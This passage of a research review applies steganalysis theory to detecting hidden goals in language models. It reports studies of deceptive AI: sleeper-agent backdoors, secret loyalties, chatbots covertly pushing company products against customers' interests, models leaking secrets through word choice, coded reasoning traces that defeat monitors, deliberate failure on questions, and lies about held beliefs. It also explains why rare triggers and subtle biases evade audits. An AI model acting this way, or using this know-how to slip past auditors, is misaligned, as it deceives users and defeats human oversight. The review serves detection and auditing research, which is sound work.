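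Neural networks also helped the hiders. Barni and colleagues mention methods that automatically learn the costs of alterations and methods that adjust the hidden data to mislead a detector. *Defining Cost Function of Steganography with Large Language Models* uses language models to design the costs.

### How much accuracy survives outside the laboratory?

Planolles and colleagues define laboratory conditions as those in which the analyst knows the payload size and how the pictures were processed, including colour balance, blur and compression. These conditions are sensible for testing a hiding method, since a method that evades an analyst who knows this much should also evade one who knows less. But they exaggerate how well an analyst would detect hidden messages in pictures from an unknown source.

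A detector is less accurate on covers unlike those it was trained on, a problem called cover-source mismatch. Noise varies with the camera and with the editing and compression settings, and this variation can easily be larger than the traces of a payload. The BOSS contestants ran into the problem when they found that some test pictures came from a camera missing from the training set.

Planolles and colleagues measured the effect of a mild mismatch between training and test pictures. The pictures were crops of the same photographs, processed in the same way, and differed only in size. On pictures 256 pixels wide, a network called SID was 69.5 per cent accurate when trained on pictures of that width, but 60.9 per cent accurate when trained on pictures 1,024 pixels wide. Since guessing gives 50 per cent, the mismatch removed more than 40 per cent of the detector's advantage over guessing.

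Accuracy alone can conceal the problem. The researchers trained another network on pictures 512 pixels wide, where it was right 77.3 per cent of the time, and then tested it on other sizes:

| Width of test pictures | Accuracy | Clean pictures wrongly flagged | Payloads missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 76.3% | 28.7% | 18.8% |
| 1,024 | 76.9% | 15.7% | 30.6% |

Accuracy hardly changed, but the false-alarm rate was nearly twice as high on the small pictures as on the large ones. A warden who had set a tolerable false-alarm rate in the laboratory would not get that rate in use. The researchers tried adjusting the threshold with two related networks, but this did not restore accuracy on unfamiliar sizes. Training on a mixture of sizes reduced the variation but did not remove it.

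Ker, Bas and six other specialists had raised the general issue in 2013 in *Moving Steganography and Steganalysis from the Laboratory into the Real World*. They conceded that most published results, including their own, applied only in laboratory conditions, and argued that the field had become disconnected from practical use. The open problems they listed included mismatched training data and the need for very low false-alarm rates, since payloads are rare in ordinary traffic.

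The ALASKA challenge of 2018 and 2019 aimed to test detectors under more realistic conditions. Rémi Cogranne, Quentin Giboulot and Bas assembled colour JPEG pictures from many cameras, varied the processing at random, and used several hiding methods. They ranked entries by the share of payloads missed at a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, and the winning team missed about a quarter. Even this was easier than real inspection, because the contestants had raw photographs and the organisers' processing script, so they could produce training pictures much like the test set. The contest showed that detectors can work on widely varied pictures if they are trained on similar variety, but a warden who doesn't know where the pictures came from can't build such a training set.

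### What does "undetectable" mean in current papers?

New hiding methods still appear with claims of near-perfect concealment, and many of them hide a whole picture inside another. *StegGNN* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.56 against StegExpose, an open-source detection tool, and says this demonstrates "high undetectability" against that tool. StegExpose dates from 2014 and combines tests for least-significant-bit replacement. If it does poorly against a method, that mostly confirms that the method doesn't use least-significant-bit replacement, as *StegGNN* also concludes.

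*Style as Cover* (2026) tested its method against stronger detectors. SRNet and another network, SiaStegNet, identified its pictures with 51.5 and 51.0 per cent accuracy, compared with more than 60 per cent for most comparable methods. The researchers also varied the number of example pairs used to train the detectors. Accuracy against the older methods kept rising with more pairs, so a test with few pairs would have made those methods look safer than they were. Accuracy against the new method stayed close to 50 per cent throughout. These results are better evidence than a single score, but they cover only two networks, neither of which was designed to detect this method.

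Claims that messages hidden in images are undetectable, from F5 to HUGO and later methods, have usually meant only that the detectors of the time could not find them. Nobody can prove a stronger claim without knowing the true distribution of photographs.

### Small payloads today

In 2011 Filler judged that imperfect hiding methods were still useful because detectors were unreliable. Neural networks have since improved detection considerably, but his judgement still holds for small payloads.

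Omego and Bosy tested an adaptive scheme of their own on 10,000 greyscale photographs of 512 by 512 pixels. They used a rich model with an ensemble and two neural networks, and measured these AUROCs:

| Detector | 0.10 bits per pixel | 0.20 bits per pixel | 0.40 bits per pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich model with ensemble | 0.544 | 0.549 | 0.886 |
| Ye-Net | 0.502 | 0.542 | 0.581 |
| Yedroudj-Net | 0.504 | 0.568 | 0.930 |

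At 0.10 bits per pixel, all three detectors were close to guessing. That payload is about 3.3 kilobytes in a picture of this size, enough for about 500 words of plain text, and hiding it required altering about 2.5 per cent of the pixels. At 0.40 bits per pixel, two of the detectors performed well. The third, Ye-Net, scored low, but its training deteriorated after an early peak, so its scores are weak evidence about the scheme.

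The steep rise in AUROC between 0.20 and 0.40 bits per pixel suggests that the detectors missed some of the evidence at lower payloads. In the simple theory behind the square-root law, the gap between the average scores of clean and altered pictures grows in proportion to the number of altered pixels. Doubling the payload raised the share of altered pixels from 5.2 to 11.1 per cent, a factor of about 2.1. On that basis, Yedroudj-Net's AUROC should have risen from 0.57 to about 0.64, but it reached 0.93.

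Part of the difference must come from the sender's side, because a longer message uses up the best hiding places and forces alterations into smoother areas, where each one is easier to detect. But a network trained on a very faint signal may also fail to learn it at all, and then perform near chance even though usable evidence remains in the pictures. The figures don't show how much each effect contributed. The detectors learned from about 7,000 pairs of pictures, SRNet was not among them, and the hiders were testing their own scheme. A stronger detector with more training data might well find something at 0.10 bits per pixel.

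Even so, an improvement of that kind would probably reduce how much a sender can hide undetected, but not to zero. After two decades of work, a good detector in the laboratory usually catches messages hidden at 0.4 bits per pixel by methods that had seemed safe. A sender can respond by hiding less, and for any given detector and a single picture, some payload is small enough that the detector does no better than guessing.

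## What in a language model corresponds to the cover, the payload and the warden?

To apply the limits of steganalysis to hidden goals, we need to match the parts of the prisoners' problem to parts of the language model case. The warden is the auditor, meaning anyone who checks a model for hidden objectives. The cover and the payload depend on whether the auditor examines the model's text, activations or weights.

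| Where auditors look | Cover | Payload | What n counts | Who holds a key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs | What the model would write without the goal | Any bias or coded content that the goal adds | Tokens or answers | Whoever can read the code; nobody, if the goal is a plain bias |
| Activations | What the model would compute without the goal | The changes that the goal causes | Prompts, and tokens within them | Whoever knows the activation condition, if there is one |
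| Weights | What ordinary training would have produced | The changes that instil the goal | Parameters of a single model | Whoever knows the activation condition, if there is one |

The number of pixels in a photograph, n, is fixed once Alice has sent it, but auditors can increase n for a language model by asking it more questions. Recording more activations for the same question helps less, because the thousands of numbers in a layer depend heavily on one another. A model has billions of weights but only one set of them, and examining them doesn't help detect a goal that comes from a prompt.

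The outputs also have no clean original. *Kerckhoffs in Prison* (Beneš and Böhme, 2024) distinguishes between altering an existing object and generating a new one with the payload already in it. In the second case, the warden has to decide which of two random processes produced the object. Language models fit this case because they generate new text rather than altering existing text. Ker borrows a distinction between artificial covers, which are mathematical objects, and empirical covers, which come from the real world. Text from a known model is artificial, since anyone with the weights and the prompt can calculate the exact probability of every next token. This could help a hider imitate the cover perfectly, but it could also give auditors the exact distribution P, which no warden has for photographs.

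### A goal is not a message

Alice hides a message for Bob to read, but a model can act on a hidden goal without anyone decoding a message, so the number of bits needed to specify a goal is a poor measure of how subtle it is. Naming one printer brand out of 1,000 takes about 10 bits, whether the model promotes that brand in every answer or once a year.

A goal also has to change behaviour to matter. Alice can hide a message in the last digits of pixel values because nobody needs those digits for anything else. In contrast, a goal of selling one brand of printer must eventually affect which printers the model recommends, and auditors can count those recommendations. But they first have to guess that the goal concerns printers, and a model has many other behaviours they could count.

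*Now You (Still) See Me* (2026), a paper on evasive payloads in language models, proves a lower bound on how much information about a payload must be present in the part of a model's internal state that auditors inspect. Suppose the payload is 32 bits long, and someone with the complete internal state could recover all but 2 of them. Suppose also that the part the auditors leave out adds at most 10 bits that they couldn't predict from the rest. The part they inspect must then carry at least 32 − 2 − 10 = 20 bits of information about the payload. Averaged over payloads, the activations for a particular payload must also differ from clean activations by at least 20 bits of KL divergence.

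This is weaker than it sounds, because auditors don't know which payload to look for. Suppose the cover is 32 coin tosses and Alice replaces them with 32 encrypted bits. Each message gives one exact sequence, while random tosses could give any sequence. But encrypted messages as a group look like random tosses, so a warden who doesn't know the message learns nothing. Auditors have a better chance of finding a fixed goal than a fresh message, because the same payload is present each time they look.

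### What auditors can do that Willie cannot

Auditors have more access than Willie, who sees only the letters Alice chooses to send. They choose the prompts, repeat them as often as their budget allows, and read the activations at every layer.

Beneš and Böhme classify wardens by what they know about the sender's choices. Some can draw fresh covers from the sender's source, and some can run the hiding method on their own covers. For auditors, the equivalents are a supply of ordinary models trained in a similar way and the ability to build model organisms. The strongest warden Beneš and Böhme consider has the original cover and compares it with the suspect object. If Alice uses least-significant-bit replacement, this warden fails only when every bit of the message matches the bit it replaces. For a random 20-bit message, the chance of that is about one in a million.

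Auditors who have a copy of the model from before the suspect fine-tuning can make the same comparison. Any difference in the weights proves that somebody changed the model. But while a photograph has no innocent reason to differ from its original, a model often does, because companies openly fine-tune models to make them more polite or better at programming.

### Goals that always act and goals that wait

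Under the square-root law, Alice avoids detection by embedding at a lower rate as the cover grows. A trained model has no obvious way to lower its rate like this. It answers the first query and the millionth with the same weights, and unless it has a memory that spans conversations, it has no information about how many queries came before. A goal that is always active therefore resembles a payload embedded at a constant rate, which a good enough detector will find once the cover is large enough.

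Suppose an ordinary model recommends brand A in half of its answers and the suspect model does so in 60 per cent. Auditors can learn almost nothing from one answer. With 100 answers they can expect 10 extra recommendations, against a standard deviation of 5, and the best test has an average error of about 16 per cent. With 1,000 answers the error is below 0.1 per cent.

This inference from the law has not been proved for language models. It assumes that separate conversations give independent evidence, that the goal consistently biases the model's answers in the same direction, and that auditors know how an ordinary model would answer. A model that behaves well only when it detects an audit would violate the second assumption.

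Recognising an audit is an example of an activation condition. When its condition isn't met, a goal may leave the model's outputs unchanged, in which case no number of queries that fail to meet the condition can reveal it. The model's internal activations might still differ slightly, since the model has to check whether the condition holds, but the difference may be too small to detect.

Suppose the bias towards brand A appears in only one query in 1,000, and auditors can't tell which queries trigger it. They would need about 225 million answers to separate the suspect model from an ordinary one by three standard deviations. If they knew the trigger condition and could meet it in every query, they would need only about 225. Random queries require a million times as many answers because they make the average shift 1,000 times smaller, and the number of answers needed is inversely proportional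 to the square of the shift. This calculation applies only to weak effects. If the behaviour is blatant enough to recognise from one instance, about 3,000 random queries give a 95 per cent chance of seeing it.

An activation condition thus works somewhat like Alice's key, because whoever knows it knows where to look. Unlike a good key, however, some conditions can be met by accident. A goal that acts when a customer mentions an office depends on customers doing so, and auditors who use realistic prompts will sooner or later mention one too. Realistic prompts won't help them find a secret password that only the attacker will ever type.

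A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) proves that no method can detect backdoors universally, without assumptions about the attacker, unless the data can take only very few different values. The paper points out that detection can still work in specific scenarios, and several published methods do work. But those methods must contain some assumption about what the attacker did, whether or not their designers state it.

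### The missing reference distribution

The printer example assumed that an ordinary model recommends brand A half the time, but a real warden would have to estimate that rate. Wardens of photographs also have to estimate what is ordinary, but they can photograph similar scenes with similar cameras. It is much harder to say what a particular language model would have been like if its developer had trained it for the same purposes without the hidden goal.

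Asking the suspect model more questions doesn't solve this. Suppose innocent fine-tuned versions of the model choose brand A at different rates, averaging 50 per cent with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. With 10,000 answers, auditors can measure the suspect's rate of 60 per cent to within about one point. They still know only that it is two standard deviations above average, and if the innocent rates follow a bell curve, about one innocent model in 44 would have a rate at least that high. To learn more, they would need a better idea of how innocent models behave, which might mean training many of them.

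*The Square Root Law in Stegosystems with Imperfect Information* (Ker, 2010) derives an analogue of the usual square root law for wardens with incomplete knowledge of the cover source, so square-root limits still apply. The result is about covers in general, not fine-tuned models.

*Hide and Seek in Embedding Space* (Westphal, Navaie and Rosas, 2026) studies models that an attacker has fine-tuned to leak secrets. These models encode secrets from their prompts in their choice of words, and a partner who knows the random seeds behind the code can read them. Standard steganalysis would compare the fine-tuned model's outputs with those of the original model. Westphal and colleagues object that all fine-tuning shifts the outputs. They also prove a lower bound on the shift that a leak requires, and the bound is very small.

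To convey its message, the model sometimes has to make a different token the most likely one. The change with the smallest KL divergence gives the original top token and the required token the same probability, the geometric mean of their original probabilities, and then rescales all the probabilities to add up to one. In an example from Westphal and colleagues, the top token has a probability of 0.5 and the required token 0.3, so the geometric mean is about 0.387. Two tokens at that level plus the remaining 0.2 add up to about 0.974, and the divergence is the natural logarithm of 1/0.974, or 0.026. The code in the example carries 10 bits per token, and Westphal and colleagues consider 0.026 much lower than the shift expected from fine-tuning.

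The example favours the hider because it assumes that the required token is already the second most likely. A code that carries 10 bits per token divides the vocabulary into 1,024 groups, and the best token in the required group will often be improbable. If its probability were 0.001, the model would have to lower the probabilities of both leading tokens to reach a tie, and the minimum divergence would be about 1.03, or forty times as much. The figure of 0.026 is also for a single token, and over an answer of 100 tokens it adds up to 2.6, which is above the level at which the general error bound stops limiting detection. Auditors who knew exactly how the model should write could therefore hope to detect even this leak. But they don't know, and ordinary training could have caused a shift of the same size.

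The models that Westphal and colleagues trained hid one bit per token, and most still wrote coherent text. They diverged from the original models by more than the theoretical minimum, but within the range typical of heavy fine-tuning. Training for the leak alone lowered the models' average scores across four standard ability tests by 9 to 33 percentage points. When the researchers mixed in some ordinary training examples, the models recovered much of this loss and kept leaking. Neither a shift in the outputs nor a drop in ability is therefore a dependable sign of a leak. Westphal and colleagues instead examined the activations, and report that probes could read the secret more accurately in the leaking models than in the originals.

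### The steganographic gap

*A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test that needs no reference distribution. A model might write its reasoning trace, the working it produces before it answers, in a way that only it can fully use, which would defeat anyone who reads the trace to check on the model. Collecting harmless traces for comparison would be circular, because one would first have to know which traces are harmless.

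Their test compares two readers of the same trace. The receiver is the model suspected of using a code, and the sentinel is a trusted model of similar ability that doesn't know the code. The auditor gives both readers a task with known answers, once without the trace and once with it. The usable information I is the improvement in the best score that a reader can achieve:

I = score with the trace − score without the trace

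The steganographic gap is the difference between the two improvements:

gap = I(receiver) − I(sentinel)

The normalised gap is the gap divided by I(receiver), which equals 1 − I(sentinel) / I(receiver). It is 0 when the trace helps both readers equally and 1 when it doesn't help the sentinel at all.

In one experiment, models had to keep track of a coin through a series of flips. The researchers trained one model to write code words instead of "heads" and "tails", with two code words for each side. They trained a second model, the sentinel, that knew only one code word for each side. The first model's traces raised its own accuracy by 52 percentage points and the sentinel's by 37. The gap is 15 points, and dividing it by 52 gives a normalised gap of 0.29. With a sentinel that had learned no code words, the normalised gap was 0.92.

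The classical theory is a special case of this measure, in which the task is to say whether a message carries a payload, the receiver always knows, and the sentinel is the best possible detector. Anwar and colleagues show that the normalised gap is then 1 − TV. For one toss of the loaded coin, TV is 0.1, so the normalised gap is 0.9.

The measure also changed as expected in their other experiments. When they enciphered a growing share of the words in a trace before showing it to the sentinel, the normalised gap rose smoothly from 0 to 1. When they fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 2,000 to 6,000 examples of enciphered reasoning, the gap grew with the number of examples. Giving the sentinel more time to think reduced the gap, because it worked out the code words more often. The researchers planted all of these codes because they considered the models' own abilities in this area still rudimentary, and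 a code that a model develops by itself during training might be less tidy.

They compared the gap with paraphrasing, which an active warden would do to a text. The models summarised loan applications and used six codes to hide the applicant's nationality in the summary. Nationality determined the correct decision, and the financial facts alone allowed only about 70 per cent accuracy. The receivers decided correctly every time and the sentinel 48 to 74 per cent of the time, so all six codes produced a clear gap between the two. Light paraphrasing fully removed only one code. Heavier paraphrasing disrupted the codes that relied on format or wording, but it damaged the content of 12 to 24 per cent of the summaries, depending on the code. Codes that relied on the summary's meaning survived both, because a paraphrase is supposed to keep the meaning.

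In theory, an active warden can do better than this against some hidden messages. *A square-root law for active wardens* (Li and Craver, 2011) proves that the number of errors needed to destroy a message grows no faster than the square root of the cover's length, so spreading a message over more cover makes it more fragile. This result applies only if the sender and recipient share no key in advance. It therefore doesn't cover a model that reads its own traces, because that model always has the code already.

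### What the gap depends on

The gap depends on the choice of sentinel and task, just as classical steganalysis depends on the choice of reference distribution. A sentinel that is less capable than the receiver can produce a gap even when nothing is hidden. In the loan experiments, one sentinel scored only 48 per cent because the summaries were in an unfamiliar style. It scored 65 per cent when asked to rewrite each summary in its own style first, so about a third of the original gap was not due to the code. Anwar and colleagues recommend comparing several sentinels of different ability. A gap that persists with the most capable ones is stronger evidence of a code.

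The same trace can show a gap on one task and none on another. One of the ciphers changed letters but not digits, so the sentinel could still use the enciphered traces to solve mathematics problems, and the gap on that task stayed near zero. But the sentinel could no longer find remarks in which the model mentioned being evaluated, and the gap on that task rose sharply. Anwar and colleagues suggest testing for a range of feared harms, but they also prove that for any finite list of tasks, some payload produces no gap on any of them.

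Activation conditions are a problem here too. In another of their proofs, the trace shows only whether the right answer matches an outside circumstance, such as a random yes or no that the model will learn in use. That circumstance is missing during the audit, so the payload is useless even to the receiver and the gap is zero. Once the model learns the circumstance, it can work out the answer, and the gap is no longer zero.

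Finally, a model can pursue an undisclosed objective without using a code. In another loan experiment, the researchers trained a model to describe English applicants in a negative tone and Welsh applicants in a positive one, while penalising it for mentioning nationality. An untrained copy of the model used the tone just as well, with both reaching about 88 per cent accuracy on the loan decision. There was no positive gap because any capable reader could detect the bias, so the result is correct by the definition. A chatbot that quietly favours one brand of printer would probably pass the test in the same way.

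## Does wording a goal more subtly make it harder to detect?

A company that wants its chatbot to favour one brand of printer can be subtle about it in several ways. It can instruct the chatbot to keep the preference secret. It can have the chatbot list the brand among several good options instead of urging the customer to buy it. It can also have the chatbot promote the brand only when a customer mentions an office, so that the behaviour is rare.

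Subtle behaviour leaves less evidence in each answer, and rare behaviour leaves evidence in fewer answers, so the arithmetic of weak signals applies to both. A covert instruction doesn't necessarily reduce the evidence in either way. It may make the chatbot more restrained, but it also gives the chatbot another order to follow, and following it could leave its own trace.

### An experiment with hidden sales goals

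*The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared overt and covert instructions. The researchers wrote 540 everyday decisions, each with two options and a fictional company. In one, an airline customer who is short of money asks whether to take a $150 voucher or a $420 refund. The researchers asked each model 20 times which option it would choose, and kept a decision only if at least 80 per cent of the clear answers agreed. They then made the option the model had chosen less often the company's goal, so a model that followed the goal had to go against its own advice.

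They put the goal in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a company gives a chatbot and that customers never see. There were five versions:

- No goal.
- Overt: the objective is to get the customer to choose a particular option.
- Covert: the same objective, with an order to keep it hidden and write like a neutral, balanced adviser.
- Policy: the same objective, with a statement that management and the legal team have approved it.
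- Incentive: the same objective, with 100 points for each success and advice to consider what the customer believes, wants and fears.

Even the "overt" goal is therefore hidden from the customer. The difference is whether the prompt tells the model to hide it.

Each customer also mentioned a personal circumstance, such as anxiety or lack of money, or its opposite as a control. Fifteen models wrote 619,600 replies. Two other language models judged whether each reply pushed the company's option and whether it used the customer's circumstance as leverage. Fourteen models followed the goals. The exception, GPT-6.1-sol, pushed the company's option in at most 2.1 per cent of its replies under any version.

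Jiang and colleagues then trained detectors on three tasks, using only the conversation:

- Screening: find replies that push the option by exploiting the customer's circumstance.
- Exploitation: among replies that push the option, separate those that exploit the circumstance from ordinary sales talk.
- Attribution: among replies that push the option, tell whether the company had set a goal or the model pushed the option unprompted.

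The best detectors were small neural networks trained on labelled replies. On the exploitation task, they were about 79 per cent accurate when given only the reply and 83 per cent when also given the customer's message. General-purpose language models without this training averaged at most 62 per cent.

These are the AUROCs on replies from the nine open-source models, whose weights are public:

| Task | Training replies | Tested on overt | Tested on covert |
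|---|---|---|---|
| Screening | Same version, all available | 0.926 | 0.863 |
| Screening | Same version, equal numbers | 0.813 | 0.768 |
| Exploitation | Same version, all available | 0.889 | 0.805 |
| Exploitation | Same version, equal numbers | 0.611 | 0.661 |
| Exploitation | Overt only | 0.886 | 0.894 |
| Attribution | Same version, all available | 0.948 | 0.955 |
| Attribution | Same version, equal numbers | 0.944 | 0.955 |
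| Attribution | Overt only | 0.949 | 0.612 |

The "overt only" rows average two types of network, so their overt scores differ slightly from those in the other rows.

### Is the evidence weaker or only different?

A detector can do worse on covert goals for two reasons. The replies may contain less evidence, which would make any detector less accurate. Or they may contain just as much evidence of a different kind, which would affect only a detector trained on overt replies. Cover-source mismatch causes a similar problem for detectors of hidden messages in photographs. Training a detector on covert replies helps distinguish the two explanations.

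On the exploitation task, the drop from 0.889 to 0.805 seems to be weak evidence that subtler wording makes a goal harder to detect, because the detectors for covert replies had fewer examples to learn from. The covert prompt had made the open-source models more restrained, and the share of replies that pushed the goal fell from 54.1 to 26.2 per cent. With equal numbers of examples the gap disappeared, although those detectors had only 824 examples and learned little. The "overt only" row is more convincing. A detector trained only on overt replies did as well on covert replies as on overt ones, so the covert prompt did not make exploitation harder to recognise. Testing on a kind of vulnerability missing from the training data lowered the AUROC much more, from 0.84 to 0.73.

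On the screening task, part of the gap remained with equal training sets. The AUROC also rose across the five versions in step with how often the models pushed the company's option:

| Version | Replies that push the option | Screening AUROC, equal numbers |
|---|---|---|
| No goal | 13.9% | 0.719 |
| Covert | 26.2% | 0.768 |
| Overt | 54.1% | 0.813 |
| Policy | 62.5% | 0.833 |
| Incentive | 69.3% | 0.889 |

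AUROC does not depend on how common the positive cases are, so the replies themselves must differ. The screening results therefore suggest that the evidence in covert replies is somewhat weaker. Perhaps a model that pushes its goal less often also pushes it more gently, but five averages are not enough to establish the cause.

Covert wording changed the evidence available for attribution without weakening it. Detectors trained on overt replies fell from 0.949 to 0.612 when tested on covert ones, but a detector trained on covert replies reached 0.955. Transfer also failed in the other direction. In a separate comparison with equal training sizes, a detector trained on covert replies scored only 0.579 on overt ones. If covert replies contained a fainter version of the overt signal, a detector trained on them should have worked well on overt replies too.

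The detector may have learned to recognise the neutral-adviser style that the covert prompt asked for. None of the versions asked for that style without also setting a goal. The rates of pushing also suggest this. Without any goal, 13.9 per cent of replies push the option. If those replies would also have pushed it under the covert prompt, they make up about half of the covert pushes. Had the models written them exactly as they would have without a goal, no detector could have scored above about 0.73. The score of 0.955 therefore suggests that the covert prompt changed how the models wrote even when it did not change their advice. A detector that relies on this change in style might also flag an honest company that only wants its chatbot to sound balanced.

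Two human annotators also found the task difficult. They correctly attributed 56 and 66 per cent of 50 covert pushes, compared with 64 and 80 per cent of 50 overt ones.

### Training on several styles

Jiang and colleagues also trained attribution detectors on a mixture of all four versions that contain a goal. This raised the AUROC on covert replies from 0.533 to 0.843, while scores on the other versions fell by less than 0.02. The initial 0.533 is lower than the 0.612 in the table because these replies came from closed-source models. The detectors behind that score had been trained only on open-source models, so their training data included neither the hiding style nor the closed-source models' way of writing.

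The improvement depended on examples of concealment. When the researchers left covert replies out of the mixture, the score on the open-source models was 0.595, no better than with overt training alone. The researchers also prompted the models to hide the goal in two other ways, by writing like a caring friend or by giving only plain facts. A detector trained on those two styles and the overt one scored 0.817 on covert replies, so other disguises were a partial substitute. A detector therefore needs training examples of disguised goals, though not of the exact disguise it will face.

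### A hint can be harder to catch than an order to conceal

Telling a model to hide an influence on its answer can make that influence easier to detect. In *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, Duzan and Stickland (2026) tested this on seven models that write out their reasoning before answering. They influenced each answer in one of two ways. Implicit prompts mentioned an irrelevant detail in passing, such as criticism of an airline's labour practices. Explicit prompts told the model to act on the same detail and conceal having done so. Another language model then checked the reasoning for signs of the influence.

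In everyday choices such as booking a flight, this monitor caught 62 per cent of the changed answers under explicit instructions and 16 per cent under passing remarks. On hard multiple-choice questions, where the hint was a pattern in the position of earlier correct answers, detection was 41 percentage points lower when the hint was implicit. The difference was 11 points when models rated essays, job applicants and the like. On coding tasks, detection was almost the same for both forms, at 94 and 93 per cent.

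The monitor had been told exactly which influence to look for, so it probably didn't miss cases by looking for the wrong signal. More likely, the influence often didn't appear in the written reasoning at all. When the researchers rewrote the remarks so that a model had to connect several facts to act on them, detection in a subset of the everyday choices rose from 12 to 51 per cent. Duzan and Stickland suggest that a monitor with access to a model's internals might detect some of what the text leaves out, but they tested only monitors that read text.

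An instruction meant to help made the passing remarks harder to detect. When the system prompt told models to focus on practical factors such as price and convenience, detection fell from 16 to 5 per cent because the models largely stopped mentioning the remarks' influence. They still changed their answers almost as often as before.

### When the behaviour itself is subtle

Advertising is a useful test of subtle behaviour because an advertisement usually has to mention what it is selling. Heineking, Pertsch and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles*, trained detectors on chatbot answers with simple advertisements inserted, then tested them on other styles. Overt advertisements praised the product openly, while covert ones might mention it as one possibility among several. Detectors trained to find where in the answer the advertisement was remained largely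 reliable, but simpler ones that could run on a phone did not. In a related competition, Dutta, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *JU-NLP at Touché*, reported F1 scores of 0.99 to 1.00 for detecting covert advertisements. F1 combines the share of advertisements caught with the share of alarms that are correct, and 1 is perfect.

*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) tested a lie-detecting probe on the activations of two Llama models. The paper measured how often the probe scored a deceptive answer higher than a truthful answer to the same question. The probe did so almost every time when the models had been prompted to deceive, but it performed at or near chance on lies they told unprompted.

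One reason could be that the probe was trained on the wrong kind of lie, since its training examples were either written in advance or produced by models prompted to deceive. In some cases there was also little to detect. In one example, a model has to describe a delivery system that let hidden explosives through. In both the answer labelled truthful and the one labelled deceptive, the model boasts about the system's record and then discloses the explosives, in nearly the same words. The probe gave both answers a 0.09 probability of being a lie. The sample of unprompted lies was small, and the comparison cannot show how much each factor contributed.

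### When the behaviour is rare

*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) compares models that have a reason to deceive with models that are also instructed to do so. It reports that the instructions clearly made lies more frequent, but did not consistently make each lie more likely to succeed. The rarer, unprompted lies are therefore not necessarily harder to recognise than the instructed ones.

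A hidden goal can still escape an audit if the model rarely acts on it. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) describes models trained to show a secret loyalty only in narrow circumstances. In those circumstances, three of the models acted on it 55.5 to 64.5 per cent of the time, so the behaviour was not subtle. But five methods that could only question the models, without looking inside them, detected the loyalty at most 3.3 per cent of the time. Poisoned examples, designed to instil the loyalty, made up 12.5, 6.25 and 3.125 per cent of the models' training data. A fourfold reduction in that share made little difference to the behaviour or the audits, which suggests that the auditors failed because they did not recreate the circumstances that activate the loyalty.

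### Reducing the dose in steps

No published experiment appears to have measured how a probe's AUROC changes as the same hidden goal is made subtler in steps. The closest equivalent for prompts, *Neural Transparency* (2025), tested traits that the prompt states openly. It generated system prompts that called for a personality trait at five strengths, then measured activations along a direction associated with that trait. The scores rose roughly linearly with the requested strength. If hidden goals behaved the same way and the noise stayed constant, the KL divergence would be proportional to the square of the goal's strength, just as it is proportional to the square of a hidden message's embedding rate.

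For training, the nearest equivalent is a study of false beliefs. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) trained models on factual claims of which 10, 50, 90 or 100 per cent were false. They applied the model's own final step to the activations at each layer and scored which answer was ahead, with a positive score meaning the correct one. In the late layers, the average score was about +3 to +4 when 10 per cent of the claims were false, then fell to −1.5, −4.5 and −7.3 as the share rose. The average preference therefore shifted gradually with the share of false claims, although individual beliefs often flipped abruptly during training. The score measures which answer the model is about to give, not whether an inspector could detect the tampering.

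Traces of training can also fade faster than its effects. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) compared models' activations before and after fine-tuning on a single topic. Another model could often identify the topic from the differences. When the training data also contained unrelated text, these traces shrank sharply. One of three models then also learned the intended false facts less well, but the other two lost considerably less. Minder and colleagues suspect that the traces largely reflect overfitting to very uniform training material. If so, the clarity of a trace is a poor measure of how strongly the model holds a belief or goal.

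Subtle training data can also leave an obvious trace in a model. A model can come to prefer an animal by training on number sequences from another model with the same preference. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) found no evidence of the animal in the parent model's activations while it read such numbers. But when Minder and colleagues examined a model trained on such numbers, the change in its activations on ordinary web text was enough to reveal a preference for cats.

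Once a backdoor works, the share of training data that was poisoned seems to matter little for detecting it. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) found almost no correlation between that share and the performance of linear probes. In *Thinking Wrong in Silence* (2026), a probe trained on labelled examples had an AUROC of 1.0 at every share tested, down to 1 per cent. A smaller share does not guarantee a weaker effect either. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports a hidden trait that appeared in 70 per cent of tests when about 5 per cent of the training examples were poisoned, and in 26 per cent when half of a larger training set was poisoned.

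## How clearly do hidden goals show in activations?

In 2024 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic used simple probes to look for a backdoor planted in a "sleeper agent", a model trained to behave normally when the year in the prompt was 2023 and harmfully when it was 2024. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, describes the method. The team took pairs of short prompts that differed only in the answer to a question such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" and recorded the activations at the last token of each prompt. They averaged the differences between the "yes" and "no" activations to get a direction, then scored new prompts by how far their activations lay along it.

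The probe could separate prompts that would set off the harmful behaviour from prompts that wouldn't, even though the examples used to build it contained neither the trigger nor any harmful behaviour. That was encouraging, because a real auditor wouldn't know the trigger. But some of the test prompts did contain the trigger, so the probe detected the backdoor only when its condition was met. According to the survey, the information a probe can decode from a model's activations also may not be information the model uses.

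### Does the model believe what it denies?

Later researchers asked models directly about their hidden goals and tried to detect when a denial was a lie. This is hard to test because a model trained to say that the sky is green may come to believe it, or may only learn to produce the words. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) counts a statement as a lie only if the model believes it to be false. The paper surveyed seven families of existing model organisms and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about.

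They therefore trained 13 of their own, based on two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters. They kept only the answers in which the finished models' written reasoning showed a clear sign of the hidden belief. One of these models assumes that the user is a woman. It uses the feminine form "allée" when a user asks it to translate "Yesterday I went to the bakery" into French, but says it doesn't know the user's gender when asked. Others invent academic citations or deliberately fail mathematics questions asked in English.

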